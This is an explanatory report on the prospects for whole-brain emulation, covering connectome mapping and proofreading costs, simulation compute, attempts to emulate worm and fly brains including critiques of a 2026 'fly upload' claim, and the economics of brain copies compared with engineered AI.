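After imaging, software lines up the pictures and follows each neuron from one to the next. Even rare mistakes matter, because a nerve fibre passes through so many images. If the chance of losing it at each step is e, the chance of following it correctly through n images is

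(1 − e)<sup>n</sup>

A nerve fibre one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart. If the software made one mistake in every 10,000 steps from one image to the next, it would follow the whole fibre less than 1 per cent of the time. With one mistake in a million, it would succeed about 95 per cent of the time. Some human nerve fibres are much longer, running from the top of the brain to the lower spine.

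The software makes two kinds of mistake, splitting one neuron into several pieces or merging pieces of different neurons into one. People then check and correct the results, which specialists call proofreading. Early maps relied on manual work throughout. According to *Catena* (2026), which presents a set of tracing programs, the map of a fly larva's 3,016 neurons took nearly a decade of manual work.

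For the adult male fly, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* reports that 29 experts spent three years correcting the software's output, an estimated 44 person-years. That is about half an hour per neuron. Mouse neurons are larger and have more complicated branches, and a single neuron of one of the hardest types takes around 40 hours. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports that people and programs had made over a million corrections to the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex by September 2024, but most of its neurons still needed more work.

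Experts spent about 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected in the human sample. At that rate, a whole human brain would take

86 billion × 3.5 ≈ 300 billion hours

which is 150 million people working full time for a year. At the $10 an hour that outsourced proofreaders cost, the bill would be $3 trillion. This is probably an underestimate, because in a cubic millimetre the proofreaders can stop where a fibre leaves the block.

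Two technologies could reduce the figure. The first is better software. Google's PATHFINDER assembles the traced fragments into many possible neurons, and a second program scores how closely each one resembles a real neuron. Its developers report that proofreaders can check 84 times as much tissue with it, but they tested it on high-quality images from one kind of microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues want to see the result confirmed on other data.

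The other technology is the protein barcode. A virus carries genes for several marker proteins into the brain, and each neuron makes a random combination of them, which serves as its barcode. Technicians stain the tissue for each protein in turn. If two fragments have the same barcode, they probably belong to the same cell, even if a section between them is missing. With 25 proteins that can each be present or absent, there are 2<sup>25</sup>, or about 34 million, possible barcodes. Many human neurons would have to share a barcode, but most of those would be far apart. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that only about 10 million neurons would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to.

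To see what each technology contributes, suppose that barcodes reach a fraction c of the neurons and remove all the correction work for those, while better software speeds up the rest by a factor s. With N neurons and h hours for each, the total is

H = N × h × (1 − c) ÷ s

| Method | Hours for a human brain | Cost at $10 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Existing methods | 300 billion | $3 trillion |
| Barcodes in 20% of neurons | 240 billion | $2.4 trillion |
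| Software 84 times faster | 3.6 billion | $36 billion |
| Both of these | 2.9 billion | $29 billion |
| Faster software and barcodes in 99% | 36 million | $360 million |

Barcodes are of little use until they reach nearly every cell, and the best virus that can be injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 per cent of brain cells. Only living neurons can make the barcode proteins, so a person who wanted a barcoded scan would need gene therapy throughout the brain before dying. Better software doesn't require this, so it looks more promising for human brains, while barcodes may be more useful for mouse brains.

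The figure of 3.6 billion hours depends on a low estimate of 3.5 hours per neuron. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, puts PATHFINDER's speed at 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. If that means an hour of a proofreader's time, proofreading a human brain would take about 18 billion hours, five times the first figure, and cost $180 billion. A mouse brain would take about 7 million hours and cost $74 million.

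### Plans for a whole mouse brain

Estimates of the cost and time needed to map a mouse brain have fallen quickly. Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, describes a 2023 study by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, that put imaging at $200–300 million, proofreading at another $7–21 billion, and the whole project at up to 17 years. Schons now sees a way to do it in about five years for $100 million, using expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER.

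E11 Bio (2024), the non-profit developing the barcodes, expects its methods to make whole-brain connectomes at least 100 times cheaper. A 100-fold reduction would lower Wellcome's estimate to roughly $70–210 million. This agrees with Schons's forecast, but the two are hardly independent, since Schons relies partly on E11 Bio's technology. Nobody has yet used the three methods together on a whole brain.

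The funded projects are more modest. The Harvard team has NIH money to image ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain, a fiftieth of the total, and the images may fill tens of petabytes. The grant is part of a programme that NIH expects to last ten years. In 2026 the programme was still inviting proposals for new mapping technology, due in February 2027, according to NIH's *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*. Schons reports that the programme aims to have the infrastructure for mapping a complete mouse brain by 2033.

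Schons estimates that mapping a whole brain for $1 billion would require the total cost per neuron to fall to about $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human. At $10 an hour, one cent pays for less than four seconds of a proofreader's time, so people could check only a tiny fraction of the neurons. If software does nearly all the proofreading, Schons expects the first human connectome to cost about $100 billion and later ones tens of billions. Forrest Collman, who worked on the mouse cortex map, told The New York Times (2025) that a human brain "right now feels like outside the range of what is possible".

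### Working out what the cells do

Simulating a brain requires synaptic and electrical values that even a perfect connectome, or wiring diagram, leaves out. Finding those values is the least developed step. Researchers have done all the other steps on some small brain or piece of tissue, but no one can yet read these values from a scan.

Microscope images give some clues to how synapses behave. In one part of the mouse cortex, researchers measured the strength of synapses electrically, then examined the same synapses under an electron microscope and found that larger ones were reliably stronger. Software can also often identify from images which neurotransmitter a neuron uses. But synapses that look alike can behave differently, and their effect on a cell depends on the ion channels and branches around them.

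*Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) proposes training an AI system to turn images of brain tissue, with the important molecules labelled, into values for a simulation. The system would output a range of likely values for each synapse and each part of a cell. To train it, researchers would need many pieces of tissue that they had measured alive and then imaged dead. They would stimulate a cell with light, an electrode or a drug, record its response, fix the tissue and find the same cell in the scan.

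A system trained on enough examples of each kind of component could be applied to any brain map, so researchers would not have to measure every neuron. This is why the idea might work for human brains. But Kording and colleagues think training it would probably take paired measurements of hundreds of kinds of synapse and cell, in different states and under several kinds of disturbance. If, say, 500 kinds each needed 1,000 examples under ten conditions, that would be five million measurements. No standard collection of such data exists, and skilled people still do much of the measuring by hand, one cell at a time, though automated methods that use light are getting faster.

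Physics makes it very hard to record every neuron in a living mammal's brain, though it would be simpler to build a model by adjusting it until it matched such recordings. Light scatters in brain tissue, so even the best microscopes see only about a millimetre deep. Stronger light heats and damages cells, and enough electrodes to cover a brain would destroy it. The largest recordings cover about a million of a mouse's 70 million neurons. No one has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once while telling individual cells apart. Dead tissue avoids these limits because a laboratory can cut it up and image the pieces in parallel for as long as necessary, so maps are improving much faster than recordings. Kording and colleagues estimate that the amount of data from electrical recordings doubles only about every seven years.

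Some modellers compensate for missing data by deciding what a circuit does and adjusting the unknown values until the model does the same. This can work well when the circuit's function is known. But it requires the functional understanding that emulation was supposed to do without, and the values may be wrong for other tasks. If people had to fill in most of a brain this way, the result would be much weaker evidence against the understanding claim.

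Kording and colleagues would start with the retina, as Sandberg and Bostrom would, and test their approach on cell types and drugs that were not in the training data. They accept that if the approach failed even there, the programme would fail. In May 2026, the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, still listed predicting what neurons do from their connections and molecules among the unsolved problems. This step also has the weakest commercial support, though that could change. A system that predicted how a drug alters a brain circuit would be valuable to drug companies, which often discover only in late trials that a treatment doesn't work.

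### Running the model

The computing power needed depends almost entirely on how much detail an emulation turns out to need. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated what it would take to emulate a human brain in real time at different levels of detail. For scale, the supercomputer El Capitan performs about 1.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second.

| Level of detail | Operations per second | Machines like El Capitan |
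|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking network | 10<sup>18</sup> | About half of one |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10<sup>22</sup> | About 6,000 |
| 6. Metabolome | 10<sup>25</sup> | About 6 million |
| 7. Proteome | 10<sup>26</sup> | About 60 million |
| 9. Distribution of protein complexes | 10<sup>30</sup> | About 600 billion |

Computers are already fast enough for emulation at the simplest of these levels, but they will be too slow for level 6 and beyond for a long time. The speed needed for the levels in between is uncertain, because modellers can divide a cell into a few compartments or thousands. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a human brain with five compartments per neuron would need a cluster close to the size of Colossus, which the AI company xAI first built with 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs). Their estimate leaves out long-term changes in the synapses, so the emulation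 could not form new memories.

Memory is a tighter limit than processing speed. Schons estimates that simulating the simplest neurons would take about 20 GPUs for a mouse brain and about 20,000 for a human brain. The human brain would also need one to three petabytes of memory, which allows only six to eighteen bytes for each of its 170 trillion synapses. The processors also have to exchange signals constantly, since a neuron on one chip may connect to thousands on others. Over the past two decades, processing speed has roughly tripled every two years, while the speed of connections between chips has risen only 1.4-fold every two years, so processors are idle much of the time until data arrives.

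A 2024 simulation from Fudan University in China was a useful test of the hardware, but it did not emulate any person's brain. It ran 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 GPUs at 1/120 of normal speed. Each neuron averaged only 600 synapses, several times fewer than in a real brain. The researchers had no human connectome, so they estimated the wiring from an MRI scan about a million times too coarse to show single cells.

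Most brain simulations update every synapse about 10,000 times a second, although a typical synapse may receive only one or a few spikes in that time. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to cut the computing needed by a few orders of magnitude, though the savings shrink when many neurons fire at once. Simulated bodies are also improving, largely thanks to robotics. AI companies have their own reasons to build larger clusters with faster connections, so emulation can get much of its hardware without paying for its development.

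### What money and AI can speed up

Money can buy more microscopes, and AI is already speeding up tracing, error correction and image processing. AI can also write faster simulation programs and help choose experiments. But none of this makes tissue react faster. A virus needs days or weeks to produce its proteins in the living animal, and the chemical steps for one expanded sample then take four or five days. Breeding a line of animals that make the proteins themselves can take months or years. Experiments on learning must last as long as the learning, which may take days.

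A standard formula from computing shows why these delays matter. If people can speed up a fraction p of a project by a factor s, the whole project gets faster by

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI did 80 per cent of the work 100 times faster, the whole project would go only 4.8 times faster, because the remaining fifth would take as long as before. More laboratories can run separate experiments at the same time, but experiments that depend on earlier results must still wait for them. Schons expects AI to help greatly with some steps but doubts that the gains will multiply across a process with dozens of stages that must happen in order.

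The slow experiments matter most in working out what cells do. To learn which molecules to label, researchers have to build a model from one set of labels, compare it with living tissue, and try another set if the model fails. Schons mentions that a model might need hundreds of labels instead of a few. It would be much better to find out which labels are needed on flies or mice, because a scan destroys the brain, and a team that had stained a person's brain for the wrong proteins might be unable to redo it.

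## What have attempts to copy worm and fly brains shown?

Worms and flies are the obvious animals for testing whether a wiring map can be turned into a working copy. Researchers have had a map of a worm's nervous system since 1986 and a complete map of an adult fly's brain since 2024, but nobody has emulated either animal. The fly results are still more encouraging than the long history of work on the worm would suggest, although the most famous of them, the "fly upload" of March 2026, adds little evidence.

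### A scale for success

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap ranks progress towards emulation in steps, which apply to a fly as well as to a person.

| Success level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1a. Parts list | An inventory of the brain's parts at some scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b. Complete scan | A detailed three-dimensional scan of one whole brain |
| 2. Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined, so that every part has its place and properties |
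| 3. Functional emulation | A running model with the basic activity typical of the species |
| 4. Species generic emulation | The species' full range of behaviour and learning |
| 5. Individual emulation | Closer resemblance to one particular brain than to any other |

These levels rank a model by what it achieves, not by how much detail it contains, so a simple model could in principle rank high. A level 4 fly would forage, court, sleep, learn and fly, while a level 5 fly would also have the memories and quirks of the particular fly whose brain was imaged. Further levels concern social roles, conscious experience and personal identity, and make little sense for insects.

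### Why the worm has resisted

The adult hermaphrodite of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, has only 302 neurons. The biologist John White and colleagues published a wiring map of these neurons in 1986, and a cheap laptop can run 302 simple model neurons. There is still no emulation because it is hard to translate the map into a model, not because scanning or computing power is lacking.

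Like other connectomes, the worm's map lacks the strength of each connection, so modellers usually use the number of synapses instead. They infer whether a connection excites or inhibits from the neurotransmitter the neuron releases. Most of the worm's neurons also don't fire spikes. Their voltage and the signal they pass on rise and fall smoothly, so a modeller needs the whole shape of each cell's response, not just a threshold. Recording from the cells with electrodes is slow because they are so small.

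Even a correct model of every synapse would be incomplete. Researchers have activated worm neurons with light and watched which others responded, and the wiring alone predicted the responses poorly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, take this as evidence that signals outside the synapses, such as neuromodulators, matter too.

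OpenWorm, an open-source project begun in 2011, set out to simulate a whole worm. It has produced a simulated body and tools for modelling the neurons, but no simulated worm with the normal range of behaviour of a real one. Other groups have since connected models of the worm's nervous system to simulated bodies and surroundings, but their data have the same gaps.

The worm may be harder to copy because it has so few neurons. Many of them do a job that no other cell does, so one badly modelled cell could ruin a behaviour. A fly has more than 400 times as many neurons, so some errors might average out. This explanation is a guess, and the fly studies have also mostly addressed easier questions.

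Researchers have had a map of the worm's neural connections, its connectome, for forty years and still have not copied its brain. This is strong evidence that a connectome is not enough. It is weaker evidence that copying a brain requires understanding how it functions, because most of what worm modellers lack is knowledge of its individual parts.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Shiu and colleagues used the FlyWire connectome to model 127,400 neurons of an adult fruit fly's brain. Each is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, which adds up its inputs, gradually forgets them, and fires if the total gets high enough. For neuron i, with voltage v<sub>i</sub> and total synaptic input g<sub>i</sub>, the equations are

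dv<sub>i</sub>/dt = (g<sub>i</sub> − (v<sub>i</sub> − V<sub>rest</sub>)) / T

dg<sub>i</sub>/dt = −g<sub>i</sub> / τ

When a connected neuron j fires, g<sub>i</sub> jumps by

w<sub>ji</sub> = ± (number of synapses from j to i) × 0.275 millivolts

The neuron's voltage starts at −52 millivolts. When it reaches −45, the neuron fires, resets, and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. The input fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds, and the voltage follows it with a slower time constant T of 20 milliseconds. Because the input fades faster than the voltage can respond, a single synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts. Roughly 160 excitatory synapses would have to act at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

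The connectome supplied the number of synapses, and software that predicts neurotransmitters from the microscope images supplied the plus and minus signs. Everything else was the same for every neuron and came from earlier experiments and models, except the 0.275 millivolts, which was the model's one free parameter. Shiu and colleagues set it so that a strong sugar signal drove a motor neuron called MN9 to about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the proboscis, the tube through which the fly eats.

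The model leaves out the shapes of the cells, direct electrical connections, neurons that don't spike, and chemicals that act at a distance. It also omits hunger and learning. Glutamate can excite or inhibit neurons in flies, but in the model it always inhibits them. Every neuron in the model is silent until stimulated, so inhibiting a resting neuron has no effect.

Given all this, the model did surprisingly well. Stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons on one side activated MN9 more strongly on the other side, which fits how a real fly curves its proboscis towards food. The model identified all ten cell types that earlier experiments had found to respond to sugar, and correctly predicted that eight of them could trigger feeding.

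The model's best result was a surprising prediction about some taste neurons that respond to low salt. Biologists had thought these neurons attracted flies, but the model predicted that they would suppress feeding unless the sugar was strong. Shiu and colleagues activated the neurons with light in living flies and confirmed both parts of the prediction. A circuit for cleaning the antennae provided a similar test. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons make 103 and 78 synapses onto the same cell. The model predicted that only the first group would drive the cell strongly, despite the similar counts, and recordings from flies confirmed this.

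### What "91 per cent" measures

Shiu and colleagues could check 164 of the model's predictions, and 91 per cent agreed with experiment. Most were yes-or-no predictions, such as whether activating a cell type would make the fly lift its proboscis. Shiu and colleagues did not test exact firing rates, which they expected the model to get wrong.

The largest group came from a screen of 106 cell types in the fly's feeding region.

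| | Proboscis lifted | Proboscis not lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted a lift | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no lift | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95 per cent, but always answering "no" would have been right for 92, or 87 per cent. The model's positive predictions are more informative. Of the 11 cell types it picked out, 10 did trigger the movement, when only 14 of the 106 could. It missed the other four. Without this screen, the overall accuracy is 84 per cent.

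Most of the model's failures match things it leaves out. One cell type, Phantom, triggers feeding in real flies but not in the model. It probably works by silencing another inhibitory cell, but in the model that cell is already silent. A second cell type, Usnea, seems to rely on a signalling molecule that the model lacks. The results also depended heavily on the assumption that glutamate is inhibitory. When Shiu and colleagues made it excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the screen's false-positive rate rose from 1 to 16 per cent.

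This is the best evidence so far that researchers can get correct answers from a wiring map without first working out what the circuit does. But they tested the model on short routes from a sense organ to a movement, which they chose partly because earlier experiments had already supplied many of the answers. The model also falls short of level 3 because it is silent until someone stimulates it, so it lacks a fly's normal background activity.

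### The "fly upload"

Philip Shiu later became head of engineering at Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that wants to upload human brains. Robin Hanson advises it, according to Marginal Revolution's *A Fly Has Been Uploaded* (2026). In early March 2026 Eon released a video of a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean off dust, and eating, while points of light flicker beside it in the shape of a fly's brain. Michael Andregg, the chief executive, then posted that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The announcement, reproduced in Human Progress' *the first multi behavior brain upload*, attributed the fly's behaviour to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". It also said the 2024 model predicted motor behaviour at 95 per cent accuracy, which matches the result from the screen of 106 cell types.

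A few days later, Eon Systems said in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) that it had built the fly by combining existing models.

| Part | Origin | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Central brain | The 2024 model, wired from the connectome | Carried signals from the senses to neurons that issue commands |
| Vision | A separate model of 64 visual cell types, with wiring from the connectome and values from training | Produced activity that hardly affected behaviour |
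| Body | NeuroMechFly, a published model with 87 joints based on an X-ray scan | Moved and touched things |
| Leg movements | Controllers that had learned to imitate real flies | Turned commands into steps |
| Links between brain and body | The company's choices | Decided how strongly each signal acted |
| Nerve cord | Absent | None |

The program passed signals from the body to the brain and back every 15 milliseconds. It controlled the body through a few "descending" neurons, which carry commands out of the brain. One set the forward speed, two steered, and others started grooming. Activity in the neuron MN9 represented eating. A real fly has more than a thousand descending neurons, and they feed into a nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, which coordinates its six legs. Andregg told Mindplex, in *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, that the company could not trace the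 real motor neurons because nobody had scanned the fly's body.

Eon compares its command neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let an observer predict the car's path without modelling the engine. The comparison is fair, but a very simple program can also steer a car along a road. Similarly, a short script that made the virtual fly groom when dusty, eat when touching sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. The connectome did carry the signals from sugar to MN9 and from dust to the grooming neurons, but Shiu and colleagues had already shown both pathways in 2024.

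Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who want emulation to succeed. Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who has long campaigned for preserving brains so that people might upload them later, called the video misleading. He said on X that fly researchers mainly lack a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, and that completing one could take decades. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, objected in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the body model hides the brain model's mistakes, because the walking controller turns even a badly timed signal into a tidy step. The foundation added that the virtual world may have been so simple that only one action made sense at any moment.

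Eon concedes most of this in its explanation. It describes the links between brain and body as somewhat arbitrary, calls the visual activity "decorative" and warns against treating the demonstration as proof that structure alone can produce a fly's behaviour. In *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu told The Transmitter that it was fair to say the demonstration was not "a full blown copy of a fly", and that he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model".

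Andregg has defended the word "upload" by arguing that uploading comes in degrees, and the roadmap's scale supports that general point. But the demonstration used the 2024 brain model, which has no background activity and does not learn, so adding a body did not move the model up the scale.

### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a University of Washington group posted an experiment that illustrated the critics' point more vividly. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's nervous system to a fly's body. The combination is absurd, since worms have no legs and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons in total.

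The program gave each of the worm's 302 neurons a smooth response and set the strength of each connection from the number of synapses. The fly's body had 148 sensors for the positions and movements of its joints. The program mixed their readings at random and fed them into the worm's 82 sensory neurons. An artificial neural network then converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces for 42 actuators in the fly's legs.

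Brunton and colleagues trained only this last network and never adjusted the worm's wiring. They used deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. The score measured how closely the movements matched the recorded leg movements of real flies.

The sphinx walked much like a fly, with realistic joint angles and well-coordinated legs. Brunton and colleagues still call the model "scientifically meaningless". They think the worm's wiring only supplied varied activity, and that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well because all the learning took place in the translator.

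The editors of the journal eLife judged the work valuable and the evidence for its basic claim solid, but the reviewers noted that Brunton and colleagues had not tried a random network or shuffled the worm's connections. Two reviewers doubted that the worm's wiring was irrelevant. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so the translator might have been using a real rhythm. If so, the same method would probably be harder to apply to a behaviour such as navigating by sight. One reviewer added that copying a short stretch of movement may be fairly simple for any large trained model.

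The criticism does not apply exactly to Eon's fly. The Transmitter reported that Eon had also used deep reinforcement learning to join its parts, but the company says it set the links by hand and used controllers that had already learned to walk. In either case, something other than the connectome produced the steps. Srinivas Turaga, who leads a group at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly.

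Turaga's group had already made a virtual fly without using a connectome or otherwise copying a brain. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes how the researchers trained a network on recordings of real flies until it could walk, fly and steer by sight. This virtual fly's behaviour is more varied than that of Eon's fly.

### How much a walking fly proves

The value of a result as evidence depends on how often a wrong model would produce it too. In the usual notation, the odds that a model is faithful change by a factor of

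P(result | faithful model) ÷ P(result | unfaithful model)

If a trained translator can make the fly walk with almost any network, the fly will almost certainly walk whether or not the network is an accurate copy of a fly's brain. Seeing it walk is then very weak evidence that the copy is accurate.

Shiu and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind. A sugar signal activated MN9 in every simulation with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 when they randomly shuffled the connection strengths. Taken at face value, activation was about 100 times as likely with the real wiring as with a shuffled one.

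That figure is too generous to the real wiring, because Shiu and colleagues had tuned their free parameter on it, using the same response to sugar. A fairer comparison would tune each shuffled network as well. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) examines this problem in a model of how flies learn about smells, using 200 combinations of values for the model's many unknowns. The real wiring beat the comparison wiring in 51 per cent of all the combinations, but in 88 per cent of the 95 with which the model learned well. A modeller who adjusts the unknown values until the model works will therefore tend to choose ones that favour the real wiring. However, recordings from living flies pointed to combinations with which the real wiring mostly learned poorly, so either the model lacks something important or those recordings are a poor guide.

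The prediction about salt-sensing neurons does not have this weakness, since nobody tuned the model to produce it. A correct new prediction is better evidence than a lifelike video, even when the predicted behavior is as simple as a fly not feeding.

### Tests that a wrong model should fail

An eLife reviewer asked how Brunton and colleagues would have recognised a meaningless model if they had used a fly's brain and realistic senses. The model's behaviour would have looked right, and the set-up would not have been obviously silly.

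The simplest safeguard is to check whether a randomly connected network can produce the same behaviour, as Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested to The Transmitter. The random network needs the same body, training and amount of tuning as the connectome-based one. If it does as well, the test gives no evidence that the connectome contributed to the behaviour.

Experimenters can also interfere with the model and the animal in the same way, for example by silencing one cell type in both, and see whether both lose the same ability. They would first have to stop a trained translator from learning, because it could compensate for the damage and hide it.

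Carboncopies also wants to examine the model's internal activity. Flies have an internal compass, a ring of neurons in which a patch of activity moves around as the animal turns. An emulation should have a similar patch that follows its turns, even though watching its legs wouldn't reveal it. The foundation also wants a model's activity to match a living fly's when the fly is not performing a task. Because brain activity is noisy, this should mean similar patterns rather than identical spikes.

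A test for level 5 needs several animals. Let D(E<sub>a</sub>, b) be the difference between the behaviour of an emulation of fly a and the behaviour of fly b. The emulation is individual if

D(E<sub>a</sub>, a) < D(E<sub>a</sub>, b)

for every other fly b. A laboratory could train ten flies to avoid ten different smells, scan them, and ask someone who did not know which was which to match the emulations to the flies. By chance, one match in ten would be right. FlyWire's map cannot support such a test, because the fly it came from is dead.

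### Adding a nerve cord and learning

Eon's fly most obviously lacked a nerve cord, which newer maps include. Brunton's group had already simulated the connectome to identify a circuit that generates the walking rhythm, so the critics are not against this kind of model. In October 2026, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* reported behaviour from a simulation of the brain and cord together. The network had no training, which answers part of the sphinx objection. Some of the code was written using Anthropic's Claude models.

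The body in such work is still artificial, and coordination remains a problem. *The cyborg fly* (2026) found that reflexes survive when engineered actuators replace the fly's own muscles, but coordinated movement needs stand-ins for missing parts. A reflex is a short route from a sensor to a muscle, like the routes the 2024 model got right. Coordination depends more on timing and continuous feedback from a realistic body, and simple model neurons with identical properties reproduce timing poorly.

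*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses the brain's wiring as part of the controller that moves the body, which gives the connectome a much larger role than in Eon's fly. But the controller also learns, so the result needs the same comparison with other wirings.

Learning is necessary for level 4, and the 2024 model had none. Flies form memories of smells in a region called the mushroom body. Each smell activates a small set of cells there, and these connect to output neurons that steer the fly towards the smell or away from it. When punishment follows a smell, dopamine arrives and weakens the connections from the cells that were active. A simple version of the rule is

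change in strength = −k × (activity of the cell) × (dopamine)

where k sets the speed of learning. Cells that the smell did not activate keep their connections, so the memory should be specific to that smell.

*Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) reports adding a rule of this type to the 2024 model. The simulated fly learned to respond differently to the punished smell without changing its responses to others. A second memory reached 85.5 per cent of the strength it would have had in an untrained brain. When the rule also took account of the timing of smell and dopamine, a simulated body unlearned and relearned the association in all four cycles.

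The wiring produced this result with help from the author, who wrote the learning rule, limited it to one set of synapses and injected the punishment signal directly. An emulation can legitimately include a rule for how synapses change, because that is knowledge about the brain's parts. Choosing which synapses can change is closer to using knowledge of function, because it relies on decades of research into what the mushroom body is for. A better test would be to apply measured rules to every synapse and check whether the right ones changed.

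### Models that learn from recordings

Some of the best-funded brain models now start from recordings of brain activity rather than a wiring map. Meta, Stanford University, the brain-implant company Neuralink and others released or began building such models in 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). The teams train a large neural network on the recordings until it can predict how a brain will respond, much as AI companies train language models on text. They are betting tens of millions of dollars that more data will keep improving the predictions.

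Stanford announced its project on 2 November 2026. It plans to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Volunteers will begin by watching, listening to, remembering and describing natural scenes. A powerful MRI scanner will measure blood oxygen to within about a millimetre, and magnetic sensors will track the timing of activity to within a thousandth of a second.

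The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) sensibly proposes testing the model on conditions left out of its training and on data from other laboratories, and comparing it with simpler models. Its bolder hypothesis is that a model that matches both kinds of recording, as well as people's behaviour, might reveal activity in finer detail than either instrument can measure, comparable to recordings from electrodes inside the brain.

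A network could infer fine-grained brain activity from a coarse scan where that activity is regular enough. But a cubic millimetre of cortex holds thousands of neurons, and countless patterns of activity among them would produce the same scan reading. The network can use what it has learned about brains in general to choose a plausible pattern, but that knowledge helps much less with details peculiar to one person.

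A model of this kind is a simulation, not an emulation, however accurate its predictions. A simulation may be enough for a doctor who wants to predict how a patient's brain will react to a treatment. In November 2026, Bing Brunton, who led the sphinx experiment, and Patrick Mineault, who had examined the fly-brain videos, debated whether such models can also explain how brains work. For someone who wants to copy a particular person, missing information is a bigger problem than a lack of explanation. Most of a person's memories will never come to mind during 140 hours of recording, and those that don't will leave little trace in the record of brain activity.

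## Would a copied brain be worth its cost now that engineered AI exists?

A doctor may need only a simulation of a patient's brain, and an employer may accept anything that gets the work done. An emulation therefore has to be both faithful to the original and cheaper than the buyer's alternatives. The usual economic case for emulation dates from 1994, when the alternative to a copied worker was a human rather than engineered AI.

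### The lawyer who could be copied

In making that case, Hanson explicitly assumed that AI would be hard to build. Human labour would then remain valuable, and investors could make a lot of money by turning people into software.

His example is a contract lawyer who has become an "upload", his word for an emulation. Nobody has to raise a copy of her or send it to law school, so it can start work as soon as somebody builds the hardware. The lawyer might agree to a copy if she thought its life would be worth living. The copy could borrow the price of its own brain and body and repay the loan from its fees.

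Even if only a few uploads accepted this reasoning, they would keep making copies until legal fees fell to the lowest income any of them would work for. Many of the world's contract lawyers might then be copies of one person. Hanson expected slower change in jobs that need varied ideas, because near-identical workers would do them poorly, and in jobs that need good bodies, which early uploads would lack.

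If copies compete until their fees barely cover the cost of running them, whoever paid for the first scan cannot recover the development costs. Hanson compared this to selling software, where the price of each copy includes a share of the cost of writing the program. A family of copies could keep its fees up by agreeing to limit its numbers, though a pirate who stole one could make millions more copies.

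### The cost condition

The argument can be written as a condition. Let D be the cost of developing the technology, S the cost of scanning one brain, n the number of copies, and r the cost of running one copy for its working life. Let w be the cost of getting the same work from the cheapest adequate substitute. Copying is worthwhile if

(D + S)/n + r < w

Suppose development and scanning together cost $30 billion, and each copy works for 20,000 hours (about ten years of full-time work) and costs $5 an hour to run. Then r, the cost of running one copy, is $100,000.

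| Cheapest substitute | Cost per hour | Cost for 20,000 hours (w) | Copies needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior professional | $200 | $4 million | About 7,700 |
| AI system | $10 | $200,000 | 300,000 |
| Cheaper AI system | $1 | $20,000 | No number is enough |

When the substitute is a paid human worker, a few thousand copies repay an enormous investment, which is why Hanson's case was so attractive. The last row shows the weakness in that case, which is that making more copies spreads the cost of development and scanning but doesn't lower the cost of running each one. Once a substitute costs less than running the emulation, the emulation isn't worth running, even if the scan was free.

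The running cost also includes any pay the copy insists on. The lawyer in Hanson's example won't agree to a copy below a minimum income, and a government that gave emulations legal rights might set a higher minimum.

### What the buyers want

Tyler doubts that copied brains would find customers. A brain scan produces a controller for a human body, so the owner must also supply a real or virtual body. Search companies, hedge funds and intelligence agencies are best placed to pay for intelligent machines, and they want "something enormous with super-human abilities" rather than another human-sized mind. A copied person may also have ambitions that conflict with the work, and Tyler says nobody will buy a toilet-cleaning robot that wants to become a television star in Australia.

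He was right about who would pay, since Google is now one of the leading AI developers. He was less accurate in predicting that the first powerful machines would avoid competing directly with people. AI companies now sell systems that do whole tasks an employee would otherwise do. So buyers want machines that can do human work, but they have shown little sign of wanting those machines to have human minds.

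Tyler also questioned the advantage of an emulation arriving already trained, arguing that training takes a long time only for machines that have to practise in the physical world. A computer can go through training material on the internet at high speed, and language models have since learned in roughly this way. An emulation may still have the advantage in skills that nobody has written down, such as a surgeon's feel for tissue, but an emulated surgeon would need very good artificial hands to use that skill.

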